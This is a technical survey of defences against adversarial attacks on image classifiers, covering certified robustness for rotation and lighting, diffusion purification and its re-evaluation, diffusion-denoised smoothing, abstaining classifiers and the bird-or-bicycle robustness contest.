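Step 3 has to cover infinitely many angles. TSS measures the distance at a finer set of angles and uses a proven limit on how fast that distance can change between them. The finer set adds no work for the classifier because this step only compares images. TSS also blacks out everything outside a central circle, because rotation moves the corners out of the frame.

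Certifying an ImageNet picture takes roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds, but the loss of accuracy is a bigger problem. The pixel noise needed for rotation cuts clean accuracy from 74.4% for an undefended model to 46.2%, while the brightness defence keeps it at 72.2%. Reducing the noise improves clean accuracy, but the radii become too small to cover the gaps between angles, and certified accuracy falls from 30.4% to 9.8%.

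### Results on ImageNet

The table gives percentages for 500 ImageNet pictures. The last two columns show measured accuracy under attacks that search for the worst setting.

| Change | TSS, certified | TSS, under attack | Undefended, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0 | 70.4 | 18.4 |
| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6 | 52.6 | 8.2 |
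| Milder blur, shift, brightness and contrast together | 32.8 | 47.4 | 4.0 |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4 | 37.8 | 37.0 |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4 | 36.4 | 49.8 |
| Rotation ±30° with brightness ±20% | 26.8 | 36.8 | 21.2 |
| The same with ℓ2 noise up to 0.05 | 26.6 | 36.4 | 14.0 |

The defence is clearly worth having against brightness, contrast and blur changes, even without the proof. It makes almost no difference against rotation alone, and the undefended model does better against scaling, because these attacks are fairly weak on their own and smoothing lowers clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, TSS's certified accuracy was 63.6% against rotations of up to 30°, while the undefended model's accuracy under attack was only 21.4%.

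The combined certificates are useful because attackers can mix changes, as Tramèr and Boneh showed for noise and rotation. But the noise in the last row is tiny. A size of 0.05 lets an attacker change one colour value by about 13 steps out of 255, or every value by a thirtieth of a step.

Li, Weber and colleagues also took models trained for blur, shift, brightness and contrast and tested them on corruptions the certificate doesn't cover, such as fog and frost. On CIFAR-10 the models reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 53.9% for an undefended model and 65.6% for AugMix, a training method designed for such corruptions. On ImageNet they reached 21.9%, below AugMix's 25.7%. Nobody had optimised these corruptions to fool the models, so the results are only weak evidence of how the models would handle unforeseen attacks.

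The rotation certificate also covers only rotation of the whole image within its plane. It does not apply if somebody turns a road sign on its post, because the sign moves but the street behind it does not.

### Learning a perturbation set from examples

No formula covers every way daylight can fall on a street, so Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, proposed learning such changes from pairs of images that show the same thing before and after a real change.

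They used a conditional variational autoencoder, which consists of several networks trained together. An encoder receives both images and summarises the difference in a short list of numbers, the code z. A decoder g receives the original x and the code, and tries to reproduce the altered image. A third network predicts from the original alone which codes are likely, and training penalises codes that stray far from this prediction. After suitable rescaling of the codes, the learned perturbation set is

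$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

An attacker, or a designer using adversarial training, can search this set by running PGD on the code. Wong and Kolter certify robustness by applying randomized smoothing to the code, which gives an ℓ2 radius in the space of codes instead of pixels.

They proposed two tests for a learned set. It should contain a close copy of each real altered image, and random codes should be reasonably likely to produce such images. They proved that a sufficiently well-trained autoencoder passes both, but acknowledged that autoencoders may not reach the theoretical optimum in practice.

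For CIFAR-10, the set was learned from twelve artificial corruptions, including kinds of blur and weather. The table gives percentage accuracy. "Worst case" is the accuracy under an attack that searches the learned set at a radius of 10.2.

| Training | Clean | Corrupted | New corruptions | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 10.1 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 23.6 |
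| On the corrupted images themselves | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 17.8 |
| On random samples from the learned set | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 43.4 |
| Adversarial training on the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set also improved accuracy on three corruptions absent from training, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. The last two rows have an advantage in the worst-case column because the attack searches the same set that those models trained on. Wong and Kolter also overstate the gain in one place by comparing 66% with 17.8%, which were measured at different radii. At the smaller radius of 3.9, training on the corrupted images gave 37.2%.

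The lighting experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions. The task was to label the material at each point in the picture. Compared with training directly on the photographs, adversarial training on the learned set of lighting changes raised worst-case accuracy from 27.1% to 35.4% but lowered accuracy under real lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

### What a learned certificate leaves open

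Such a certificate covers only the images the decoder can produce, which may not include the one an attacker makes. The average error in copying unseen corrupted images was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error, the measure that Wong and Kolter give as an example, the typical error is about 0.07 per colour value, more than twice the usual ℓ∞ radius on CIFAR-10. The real image could then differ enough from its nearest copy to be misclassified, even if the certificate covers the copy.

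The largest radius tested, 10.2, is the 75th percentile of the codes, so about a quarter of the real corruptions had codes outside even the largest set. The examples also came from ordinary variation, so an attacker with a coloured spotlight may create lighting unlike any of the 25 conditions. No test on the collected photographs would reveal this omission.

The guarantee for learned changes is also difficult to apply in a deployed system, because a radius in the space of codes covers changes around a known original and the system receives only the altered image. Brightness changes avoid this problem. Two of them combine into a single brightness change, so the defender can add random changes to whatever image arrives. Changes made by a learned decoder don't generally combine this way.

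### The case against relying on certificates

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, argue that even a correct certificate can mislead its users. A certificate gives a distance within which the model's answer stays the same, but does not show that the answer is right. For example, if a useless classifier gave every input the same label with a vote share of 75%, smoothing at a noise level of 0.5 would certify every answer to a radius of 0.34.

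An attacked image can also receive a certificate for its wrong label. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius certified around the attacked image. As with patch certificates, a deployed system has no correct label to check against, so Cullen and colleagues conclude that the only reliable information it gets is that some inputs are not certified.

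They also object that an attacker can use a different norm or a rotation, which most certificates do not cover, and that one who can see the certificates learns where not to search for adversarial examples. They add that an organisation that believes its model has a guarantee may neglect other precautions, which would make certification "security theater".

Their remedy is to start from applications. Researchers should test on data that resemble real use and explain what a radius means for those data. A radius of 2 around an image might contain no other natural image in one dataset and thousands in another. They should also report time, memory and how easily the work runs in parallel, because methods differ. Smoothing needs many runs of the model but little memory, while interval methods may need only one pass but a lot of memory. Certification would be one part of a wider system of risk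 management, alongside rules, screening and human staff, and it would need reliable, openly audited code.

### The case for certifying small changes

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) had already defended this research in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, while conceding that its practical impact was unclear and that few organisations used certified defences. They consider resistance to small ℓp changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses, because a model that fails when an image changes imperceptibly is unsafe, whatever else an attacker might do.

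They also argue that ℓp methods are the basis for wider guarantees. TSS supports this, since it certifies rotation by joining many small ℓ2 balls. General similarity of meaning, by contrast, has no formal definition that a proof could use. If a second neural network judges whether two images mean the same thing, an attacker may fool both networks at once. This objection partly applies to learned perturbation sets, whose boundaries are mathematically exact but are connected to the real world only by a neural network.

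Mangal and colleagues distinguish three uses of certification: to guide training, to evaluate a finished model, and to check each prediction after deployment. For evaluation, they prove that certified accuracy is still a lower bound on robust accuracy when both are averaged over all natural inputs instead of a test set. The proof assumes that, for an attack radius ε, natural inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart and that no change within ε alters the correct label. After deployment, the system can reject inputs that fail the check or pass them to a person. The check has to be fast, so they favour networks trained to limit how sharply their outputs can change. They consider smoothing to require a great deal of computation.

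### Where the two sides disagree

Cullen and colleagues and Mangal and colleagues agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds against an attacker who stays within the certified radius, and Mangal and colleagues accept that real attackers need not do so. Suppose an attacker alters a stop sign, and the system certifies the answer "yield" with a radius of 0.64. If the alteration was smaller than 0.64, the original image is within the certified radius, so the model would have wrongly answered "yield" even without the attack. If the alteration measured 2, the certificate is still mathematically true but gives no protection.

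The dispute is over how useful such a partial guarantee is and what researchers should do next. Mangal and colleagues want better training methods so that more inputs pass a minimum test. Cullen and colleagues fear that users will mistake the minimum for complete protection, and want researchers to find out what particular users need before pursuing larger radii on standard datasets. Their fear about how people will behave is plausible, but they support it by analogy with privacy guarantees rather than with a study of people who use certified models.

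For scenario-based defence, starting from applications seems the better way to choose what to certify. An engineer can measure how much the brightness varies at a particular road junction and ask for a certificate that covers that range, but can't tell from the junction whether an ℓ2 radius of 0.64 is enough. An attacker with a lamp could still produce lighting outside the measured range.

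## Cleaning inputs with diffusion models before classifying them

Unlike adversarial training and certificates, purification doesn't need a perturbation set, whether written as a formula or learned from examples. The defender trains a generative model on ordinary photographs, and it learns to produce new images that resemble them. The model then turns each incoming image into one that looks ordinary, and an unmodified classifier labels the result. Training includes no attacked images, so in principle one purifier could remove faint noise, warping or a change nobody has invented yet.

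Researchers first tried cleaning inputs with several older kinds of generative model, which *DiffAttack* (2023) lists. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) report in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* that these purifiers usually did worse than adversarial training, especially against adaptive attacks. They blamed the older generative models and proposed DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model instead.

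### How DiffPure works

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise. During training, a computer adds random noise of varying strength to photographs, and the network learns to estimate what it added. To generate a new image, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The strength of the noise depends on a time t between 0 and 1:

$$x(t) = \sqrt{\alpha(t)}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t)}\;\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

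As t rises, α(t) falls from 1 to nearly 0, so the photograph x fades and the noise ε takes over.

DiffPure runs only part of this process:

1. It adds noise to the incoming image up to a chosen time t*.
2. It runs the denoising process back from t* to 0 in steps of 0.001. Each step removes some noise and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise.
3. It passes the result to the classifier.

At t* = 0.1, a standard noise schedule gives an α of about 0.90. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, the method multiplies each value by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. The usual ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10 changes a value by at most 0.063 on this scale, so the noise is about five times as strong. It is meant to drown out the attack but leave the object recognisable, so that 100 denoising steps can then restore a clean picture.

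### How much noise to add

Nie and colleagues proved that, as t rises, the distribution of noisy attacked images never moves further from the distribution of noisy clean images. This supports using plenty of noise, but the result applies to whole distributions, so it does not guarantee that any particular image will be labelled correctly.

Their second theorem supports using little noise. With high probability, the purified image x̂ satisfies

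$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\; C_1 + \gamma(t^*)\, C_2$$

where x is the clean image, δ is the attacker's alteration and γ grows with t*. C₁ depends mainly on the number of pixels, and C₂ on how large the network's outputs can be. The bound is lowest at t* = 0, where DiffPure does nothing, so it can't show that purification helps. It is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1, the middle term is at least 27, while the usual ℓ∞ attack has an ℓ2 size of at most 3.5 on the same scale.

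The case for DiffPure therefore depends on experiments. As t* rose, clean accuracy fell steadily, while accuracy under attack rose at first and then fell. The best t* varied with the attack. In their main CIFAR-10 tests, Nie and colleagues used 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks and 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks, and they found 0.15 best against warping. A designer who does not know the attack has to guess t*, although a single value can work reasonably well against several attacks.

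Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour changes. It is probably also weak against printed patches, because noise mild enough to leave a road sign readable would also leave a bold pattern visible.

### Original results on unseen attacks

Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a t* of 0.125 throughout. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of adversarially trained models. The ℓ∞ radius was 8/255 and the ℓ2 radius was 1.

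| Defence | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ℓ∞ | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| Training on ℓ2 | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| Training on warping | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| Perceptual adversarial training | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure beat each specialist model on the attack that model was trained against, without training on any of those attacks itself. It also beat adversarial training on the standard ℓ∞ tests. On CIFAR-10 it scored 70.64%, against 65.24% for the best comparable model that used no extra data. If these figures had held, purification would have been the strongest broad-coverage defence available.

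### Why the first tests were too weak

A white-box attacker needs the gradient of the whole system, including every denoising step. The usual method of computing it stores every step's intermediate results, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has. Earlier evaluators therefore often used BPDA, a 2018 shortcut that ignores the purifier when calculating the gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why the shortcut works against JPEG compression but fails against diffusion. Compression changes a clean image very little, but a diffusion purifier changes it substantially, so ignoring the purifier gives the attacker a misleading gradient.

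Nie and colleagues recognised the memory problem and used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. The gradient is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver.

DiffPure also kept 85.42% accuracy against an attack that uses no gradients. The DiffPure paper presents this as direct evidence that misleading gradients were not inflating its results. However, it only shows that the gradient-free attack was weaker than the paper's gradient attack. An attack with better gradients might have done more damage than either.

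Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked DiffPure with better gradients than the adjoint method gives. They approximated the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps that remove the same total noise, so that the ordinary gradient calculation fits in memory. Because DiffPure adds different noise on every run, they averaged the gradient over 20 runs. They used PGD, which was more effective here than AutoAttack. Under PGD, switching from adjoint gradients to theirs reduced DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%.

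The weak tests had also obscured differences between designs. GDMP, another diffusion purifier, steers the denoised image towards the input to preserve the input's content. Lee and Kim tested it without steering and with two kinds of steering.

| Steering | Accuracy under BPDA (%) | Accuracy under Lee and Kim's attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.23 | 38.44 |
| By pixel differences | 75.59 | 24.06 |
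| By structural similarity | 74.02 | 6.88 |

Steering weakened the defence when it was tested with BPDA, presumably because an image that stays close to the attacked input also keeps more of the adversarial perturbation.

### Results after re-evaluation

Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, compute the exact gradient instead of approximating it. Their program saves the image after each denoising step, then works backwards, recalculating one step at a time. Purifiers with more steps need no extra graphics memory, but the method takes roughly twice the computing time. *ADBM* (2024) had already tested DiffPure with the same technique.

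The table gives DiffPure's accuracy under attack, in per cent. The classifiers are the same in each row, except that *ADBM*'s may differ.

| Test | Nie and colleagues, 2022 | Lee and Kim, 2023 | *ADBM*, 2024 | Du and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ radius 8/255 | 70.64 | 46.84 | 45.83 | 41.76 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 0.5 | 78.58 | 79.45 | – | 77.65 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ radius 4/255 | 40.93 | 38.71 | – | 22 |

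The ℓ∞ results fell far below those of adversarial training, but the result for small ℓ2 changes held up. DiffPure also keeps high clean accuracy, with 93.33% in Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. The ImageNet figure comes from only 100 images and could easily be off by eight points, but even 30% would be well below the original claim.

The re-evaluations by Lee and Kim and by Du and colleagues concentrated on norm attacks, so it is still unclear how much of the 55.0% warping result would survive. That figure is probably too high, because the original warping test relied on the same adjoint gradients as the ℓ∞ test.

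Lee and Kim also tried to improve the defence by purifying each image eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and combining ten runs. Their version reached 55.82% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.01% for a leading adversarially trained model of the same size. The attack used approximate gradients, so exact gradients might lower the result. Nie and colleagues had recommended combining DiffPure with an adversarially trained classifier, but in Lee and Kim's tests this reduced one such classifier's accuracy from 69.03% to 58.24%.

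Poor tests can also understate robustness. *DiffAttack* reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%. When Du and colleagues ran that attack and purified each of its final images 50 times, accuracy was 61.57%. They warn against counting an attack as successful the first time one random run of the purifier fails, since the same image may be classified correctly on most other runs. The appropriate criterion depends on the scenario. An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need only one misclassification, while one with a single attempt needs an image that is misclassified on most runs.

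Some recent purifiers solve a small optimisation problem for each image, using gradients of their own, and this creates a new way to get the evaluation wrong. According to *TARO* (2026), an evaluator who treats those inner gradients as constants leaves out part of the true gradient, so the attack is no longer truly white-box.

### Does the purifier actually remove the attack?

Much of DiffPure's robustness seems to come from its randomness. When Nie and colleagues kept the same diffusion model but added no fresh noise during the denoising steps, accuracy fell from 70.64% to 39.86%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes attacks in which the attacker knows both the model and the random numbers. It concludes that diffusion purifiers mainly evade the most harmful attack directions by chance and cannot remove the perturbation itself. *Shared Vulnerabilities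 in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* similarly finds that purifiers rarely restore the original image and more often smooth or redirect the perturbation.

Randomness is still a legitimate defence if the attacker can't predict it. But purification looked so broad for a different reason. If the purifier really returned every input to the range of natural images, the kind of attack would hardly matter.

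That range also depends on the training data. Du and colleagues protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with diffusion models trained on other datasets. A model trained on CINIC-10, which combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, gave 37.89% accuracy under attack, slightly more than the 35.48% from a similar model trained on CIFAR-10 itself. One trained on the FOOD dataset gave only 7.65%. Purification therefore relies on an assumption about the inputs rather than the attack, and a designer can at least check that assumption before deployment.

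### What purification costs

Nie and colleagues measured the time per image on one graphics processor.

| Images | Classifier alone | With DiffPure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, t* = 0.1 | 0.055 seconds | 10.56 seconds |
| ImageNet, t* = 0.15 | 0.062 seconds | 17.14 seconds |

They conclude that DiffPure is unsuitable for real-time tasks. Newer processors and faster samplers would shorten these times, but voting over 50 purifications, as in Du and colleagues' evaluation, would lengthen them.

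Testing also takes a lot of computation, because an attack runs the purifier thousands of times. Du and colleagues say that 100 rounds of PGD can take several days. *Keep It Real* (2025) used two high-end processors for two days to attack a weaker purifier with only nine steps, and estimated its worst-case accuracy at 14.1%. These long running times help explain why the samples are so small, and make it tempting to use a faster, weaker attack.

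### A certificate from one denoising step

A diffusion model can also improve randomized smoothing, which normally requires a classifier trained on noisy images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) instead combines a published diffusion model with a published classifier, without retraining either.

Smoothing adds noise with standard deviation σ to the image, whereas a diffusion model expects a faded image with noise. The two match if the defender multiplies the noisy image by √α and picks the time t at which

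$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha(t)}{\alpha(t)}$$

If σ is 0.5, for example, α must be 0.8. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image in a single step, and the classifier labels it. The defender repeats this with fresh noise, 10,000 times per image for ImageNet and 100,000 times for CIFAR-10, and computes the radius from the votes. The usual proof for smoothing still applies because it holds for any classifier, including one with a denoiser in front.

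Carlini and colleagues used one denoising step because repeated denoising can invent details. Each step adds fresh noise, which destroys information about the original image, and the model replaces it with plausible details. The result is sharper than the output of a single step but usually less faithful, and it may show a different object. The fresh noise seems to be the main problem, since a multi-step method without it gave better clean accuracy than one step in their CIFAR-10 tests, though it ran the diffusion model 35 times per image.

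The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The second column shows the best of the earlier methods that Carlini and colleagues list.

| ℓ2 radius | Best earlier method | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57.0 | 71.1 |
| 1 | 44.6 | 54.3 |
| 1.5 | 39.8 | 38.1 |
| 2 | 30.4 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 23.4 | 13.1 |

At a radius of 0.5, clean accuracy was 82.8%, also far higher than before. Carlini and colleagues' table shows a lead only at radii of 0.5 and 1, although they claim the best results up to 2. With stronger noise, even a single denoising step tends to produce features of the wrong class.

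Part of the gain came from a better classifier. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, a large classifier pretrained on extra images reached 63.0% accuracy, while a smaller one trained only on CIFAR-10 reached 55.7%. Briefly training the smaller one on denoised images raised its accuracy to 63.8%, which made up the difference without extra data.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (*DiffSmooth*, 2023) improved results at larger radii by adding a second, local round of smoothing after the diffusion model. They report raising the best certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 1.5 from 36.0% to 53.0%, but Carlini and colleagues list an older method at 39.8%, so the true gain may be nearer 13 points. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the remaining mismatch between denoised images and the clean images the classifier was trained on.

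Certification is slow even with one denoising step. At the reported speed of 825 images per second, processing the 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image takes about two minutes. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image. At that speed, the 10,000 copies used for each certificate would take about four hours, or about eight minutes if the figure is for a batch of 32.

The 71.1% is certified, so no future attack can lower it as Du and colleagues lowered DiffPure's accuracy on ImageNet. But the certificate covers only ℓ2 changes of up to 0.5, while the ℓ∞ attack in their test can produce an ℓ2 change of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. For changes that large, and for warping that changes an image by more than the certified distance, the only evidence for diffusion purifiers still comes from tests.

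## Declining to classify unusual inputs

A purifier followed by a classifier must answer even when the purifier has failed to clean the input. A system that can abstain may refuse the input instead, for example by passing it to a person. The defender doesn't have to list the possible attacks, because refusal is a safe response to a printed patch, odd lighting or a change nobody has thought of. The system only has to detect inputs on which its answer might be wrong.

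### Two kinds of cost

A system that refuses every input never gives a wrong answer, so counting wrong answers isn't enough to judge a system that can refuse. *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (2021) defines two error rates: the nominal error is the share of unattacked inputs that the system mislabels or refuses, and the adversarial error is the share of attacked inputs that it mislabels.

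Suppose a system receives 1,000 clean images, mislabels 40 and refuses 60. Its nominal error is 10%, because refusing a clean image counts as an error. If it then receives 1,000 attacked images, labels 250 correctly, mislabels 50 and refuses 700, its adversarial error is only 5%, because refusing an attacked image counts as a success. Refusing more inputs lowers the adversarial error but tends to raise the nominal error. Neither figure includes the harm an attacker can do by causing refusals.

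### A guarantee for arbitrary inputs

In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner can keep both its misclassifications and its rejections of ordinary inputs low, whatever inputs the attacker submits. The guarantee needs no perturbation set, so it holds even if the attacker replaces an image with a completely different one.

The main obstacle is that an attacker who finds a single error can submit it over and over again. A system that fixes its rule for refusing inputs before it sees them can't prevent this, because any error it has missed can fill the whole test. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore let the system see the entire batch of unlabelled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. Their algorithm, Rejectron, sorts inputs into two classes:

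1. From a class C of possible classifiers, the learner picks one, h, that makes the fewest errors on n labelled training examples.
2. Nature supplies n new inputs from the same source. The attacker, who knows h, the training data and the algorithm, replaces as many of them as he likes.
3. The learner looks for another classifier in C that agrees with h on all the training examples but disagrees with it on as much of the batch as possible. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the batch, the learner refuses every input on which they disagree. It then searches again among the remaining inputs.
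4. When the largest disagreement is ε or less, the learner answers the remaining inputs with h.

The theorem assumes that some classifier in C is always right. With probability at least 1 − δ, whatever the attacker does, Rejectron answers at most a share ε* of the batch wrongly and would refuse at most a share ε* of the n original inputs, where

$$\varepsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

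and the learner sets ε to ε*. Here d is the VC dimension of C, the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. If each classifier labels an interval of the number line "yes" and everything else "no", d is 2. An interval can produce any labelling of two points, but it can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. With δ at 1%, the limit on each cost is then about 22% for 1,000 examples, 7.6% for 10,000 and 0.9% for a million.

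The limit on errors holds because the classifier that is always right is among those Rejectron considers. If h were wrong on more than ε of the batch, the correct classifier would disagree with it there, and Rejectron would have kept refusing inputs. The limit on refusals holds because Rejectron never refuses a training example. The original test inputs come from the same source, so it should rarely refuse them either.

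### An example on a line

Suppose a website measures one number for each upload, and banned uploads occupy an unknown interval of values. The training examples lie at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, and all are permitted, so the learned classifier h labels everything "permitted". The banned interval could still lie in any gap between two training examples. Declining to classify any value in these gaps would be safe, but h would then decline almost every input.

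Suppose ε is 0.2 and a batch of ten uploads arrives at 1.3, 2.6, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5, 3.6, 4.5, 5.1, 6.7 and 8.2. An interval from 3.3 to 3.6 contains no training example, so it is a possible banned interval. It would give four of the ten uploads a different label from h, more than the two that ε allows, so Rejectron rejects all four. Any other possible interval contains at most one of the remaining uploads, so Rejectron stops and labels those six "permitted". At most one of these labels is wrong, because the true banned interval can't extend past a training example.

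If the batch had contained only one upload between 3 and 4, Rejectron would have classified it. Rejectron treats an unusual input as suspicious mainly when the batch contains many like it, so it needs the whole batch.

### Distribution shift and the limits of the guarantee

The approach also works when the inputs change without an attacker. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a system trained on lung scans from before 2019 that might miss signs of COVID-19. They prove a similar limit on errors for future inputs from a new distribution Q, and a limit on refusals for future inputs from the training distribution P. The refusal rate on Q may exceed the rate on P by up to the total variation distance between the two distributions. That distance is 1 if they do not overlap, so a system facing entirely new inputs may have to refuse them all.

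In a small experiment, a version of the algorithm that uses no labels was trained on lower-case handwritten letters and then tested on a mixture of lower and upper case. It achieved high accuracy, and most of the letters it refused to classify were capitals. In another test, most of the inputs it refused were repeated errors submitted by a simulated spammer.

The guarantee requires waiting for a batch of inputs, which is possible when a website checks the day's uploads each night but not when a car has to read a road sign. An attacker who replaces 30% of a batch can also make the system refuse all of that 30%.

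This approach needs a lot of data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes of classifier, halving the total of errors and refusals takes about four times as many training and test examples. Image classifiers also have a VC dimension, d, far above 2. If d were 10 million, which is probably low for a modern network, the limit would stay above 100% until n reached about 600 million.

The assumption that some classifier in C is always right also matters. If even the best one is wrong on a fraction η of inputs, no learner can in general guarantee that its errors and refusals total less than a constant multiple of √η. When η is 1%, √η is 10%. Rejectron also has to find classifiers with the fewest possible errors, and training neural networks only approximates this. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that if the training data under-represent a group of people, the system may refuse that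 group's inputs far more often.

### Training a network to be unsure

A network that classifies images one at a time can abstain when its confidence is low. But networks are often confident when they are wrong. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, suggest that ordinary adversarial training contributes to this problem. It trains the model to be confident throughout the perturbation set, and this confidence extends beyond the set, where the model's answer may be wrong.

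Their method, CCAT, instead teaches the model to become less confident as an attacked image moves away from the original. For K classes, the target that the model learns to output is

$$\tilde y = \lambda \cdot \mathrm{onehot}(y) + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda = \left(1 - \min\left(1, \frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\right)\right)^{10}$$

where onehot(y) puts all the probability on the correct label. With ten classes, an unaltered image has a target of 100% for the correct label. At a tenth of the training radius, λ is about 0.35 and the target falls to 41%. At half the radius, it is already about 10%, the same as for every other class.

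Half the images in each training step are clean, so the model still learns to label them confidently. The attack alters the other half to make the model as confident as possible in a wrong label. The designer then sets the confidence threshold so that the system accepts 99% of the clean images it labels correctly, and hopes the model will also be uncertain about larger changes and other kinds of attack.

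Stutz and colleagues tested CCAT with up to seven attack methods per norm, most of them adapted to seek high confidence. The table shows the percentage of errors among images that the attacker could get past the threshold, so lower is better. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. Both models trained only on ℓ∞ changes up to 0.03, and both could refuse images.

| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
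|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.6 | 2.1 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.03 (seen in training) | 48.3 | 39.1 | 59.9 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, radius 0.06 | 87.1 | 53.1 | 90.3 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, radius 2 | 99.5 | 29.0 | 98.3 | 52.2 |
| ℓ1, radius 24 | 99.8 | 31.7 | 98.0 | 58.8 |
| Up to 10 pixels changed | 89.4 | 3.5 | 72.3 | 23.0 |
| Any change to a 3-pixel border | 26.0 | 3.7 | 79.6 | 66.1 |

CCAT's robustness extends to other norms, and it makes fewer errors on clean images. It rejected all the attacked images that started from random noise, while the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model accepted 72.5% of them. But an attacker who can choose among these attacks would use the larger ℓ∞ change, against which CCAT has an error rate of 92.4% on CIFAR-10. Even against the attack seen in training, CCAT did worse on CIFAR-10 than ordinary adversarial training. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, had an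 error rate of 43.5% on a larger network.

The low error rates may also partly reflect how hard it is for attacks to find CCAT's errors. On SVHN, the best single run of an attack produced an error rate of 23.6%, but combining the most harmful results from 84 runs raised it to 39.1%. For a model trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked images, the same step raised the error rate only from 52.1% to 56.0%. CCAT's confidence is nearly flat near the edge of the training radius, so gradients are of little use to an attacker there, and a better search might find more errors.

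### The bird-or-bicycle contest

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), by researchers at Google Brain and OpenAI, proposed a contest to test abstention against real attackers. The model labels each picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains, and attackers can submit any unambiguous picture of a bird or a bicycle. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) mentions new photographs, 3D renderings and images from generative models as options.

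At least three people would check each submitted image. It would count only if they all agreed on the label and the object was real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture. An image of a bird riding a bicycle would not be allowed. Attackers would have the defence's code and weights, and a single confident error would break the defence. This standard is stricter than the guarantee of Goldwasser and colleagues, which permits a small share of errors.

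Defenders could use any method to decide when to abstain, and could abstain on every attacked picture. To prevent a model from abstaining on everything, the rules required it to label at least 80% of a private set of clean pictures correctly. The first defence to survive 90 days in the prize competition would win half the prize money, and attackers could win smaller prizes. A winning defence might still have been impractical, since it could abstain on one in five clear pictures of a bird or a bicycle.

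The organisers began with a warm-up against three fixed attacks. Two changed pixels, and the third rotated and shifted the picture. The organisers expected some defences to beat these attacks without being robust, and built an example themselves. It added random noise to each picture and rounded the model's confidence to 0 or 1, which stopped both pixel attacks by depriving them of useful feedback.

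The contest's repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the warm-up results. The organisers scored each model on the 80% of pictures it was most confident about. An undefended model was 92.2% accurate against rotations and shifts, but only 1.6% and 4.0% accurate against the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% against all three attacks.

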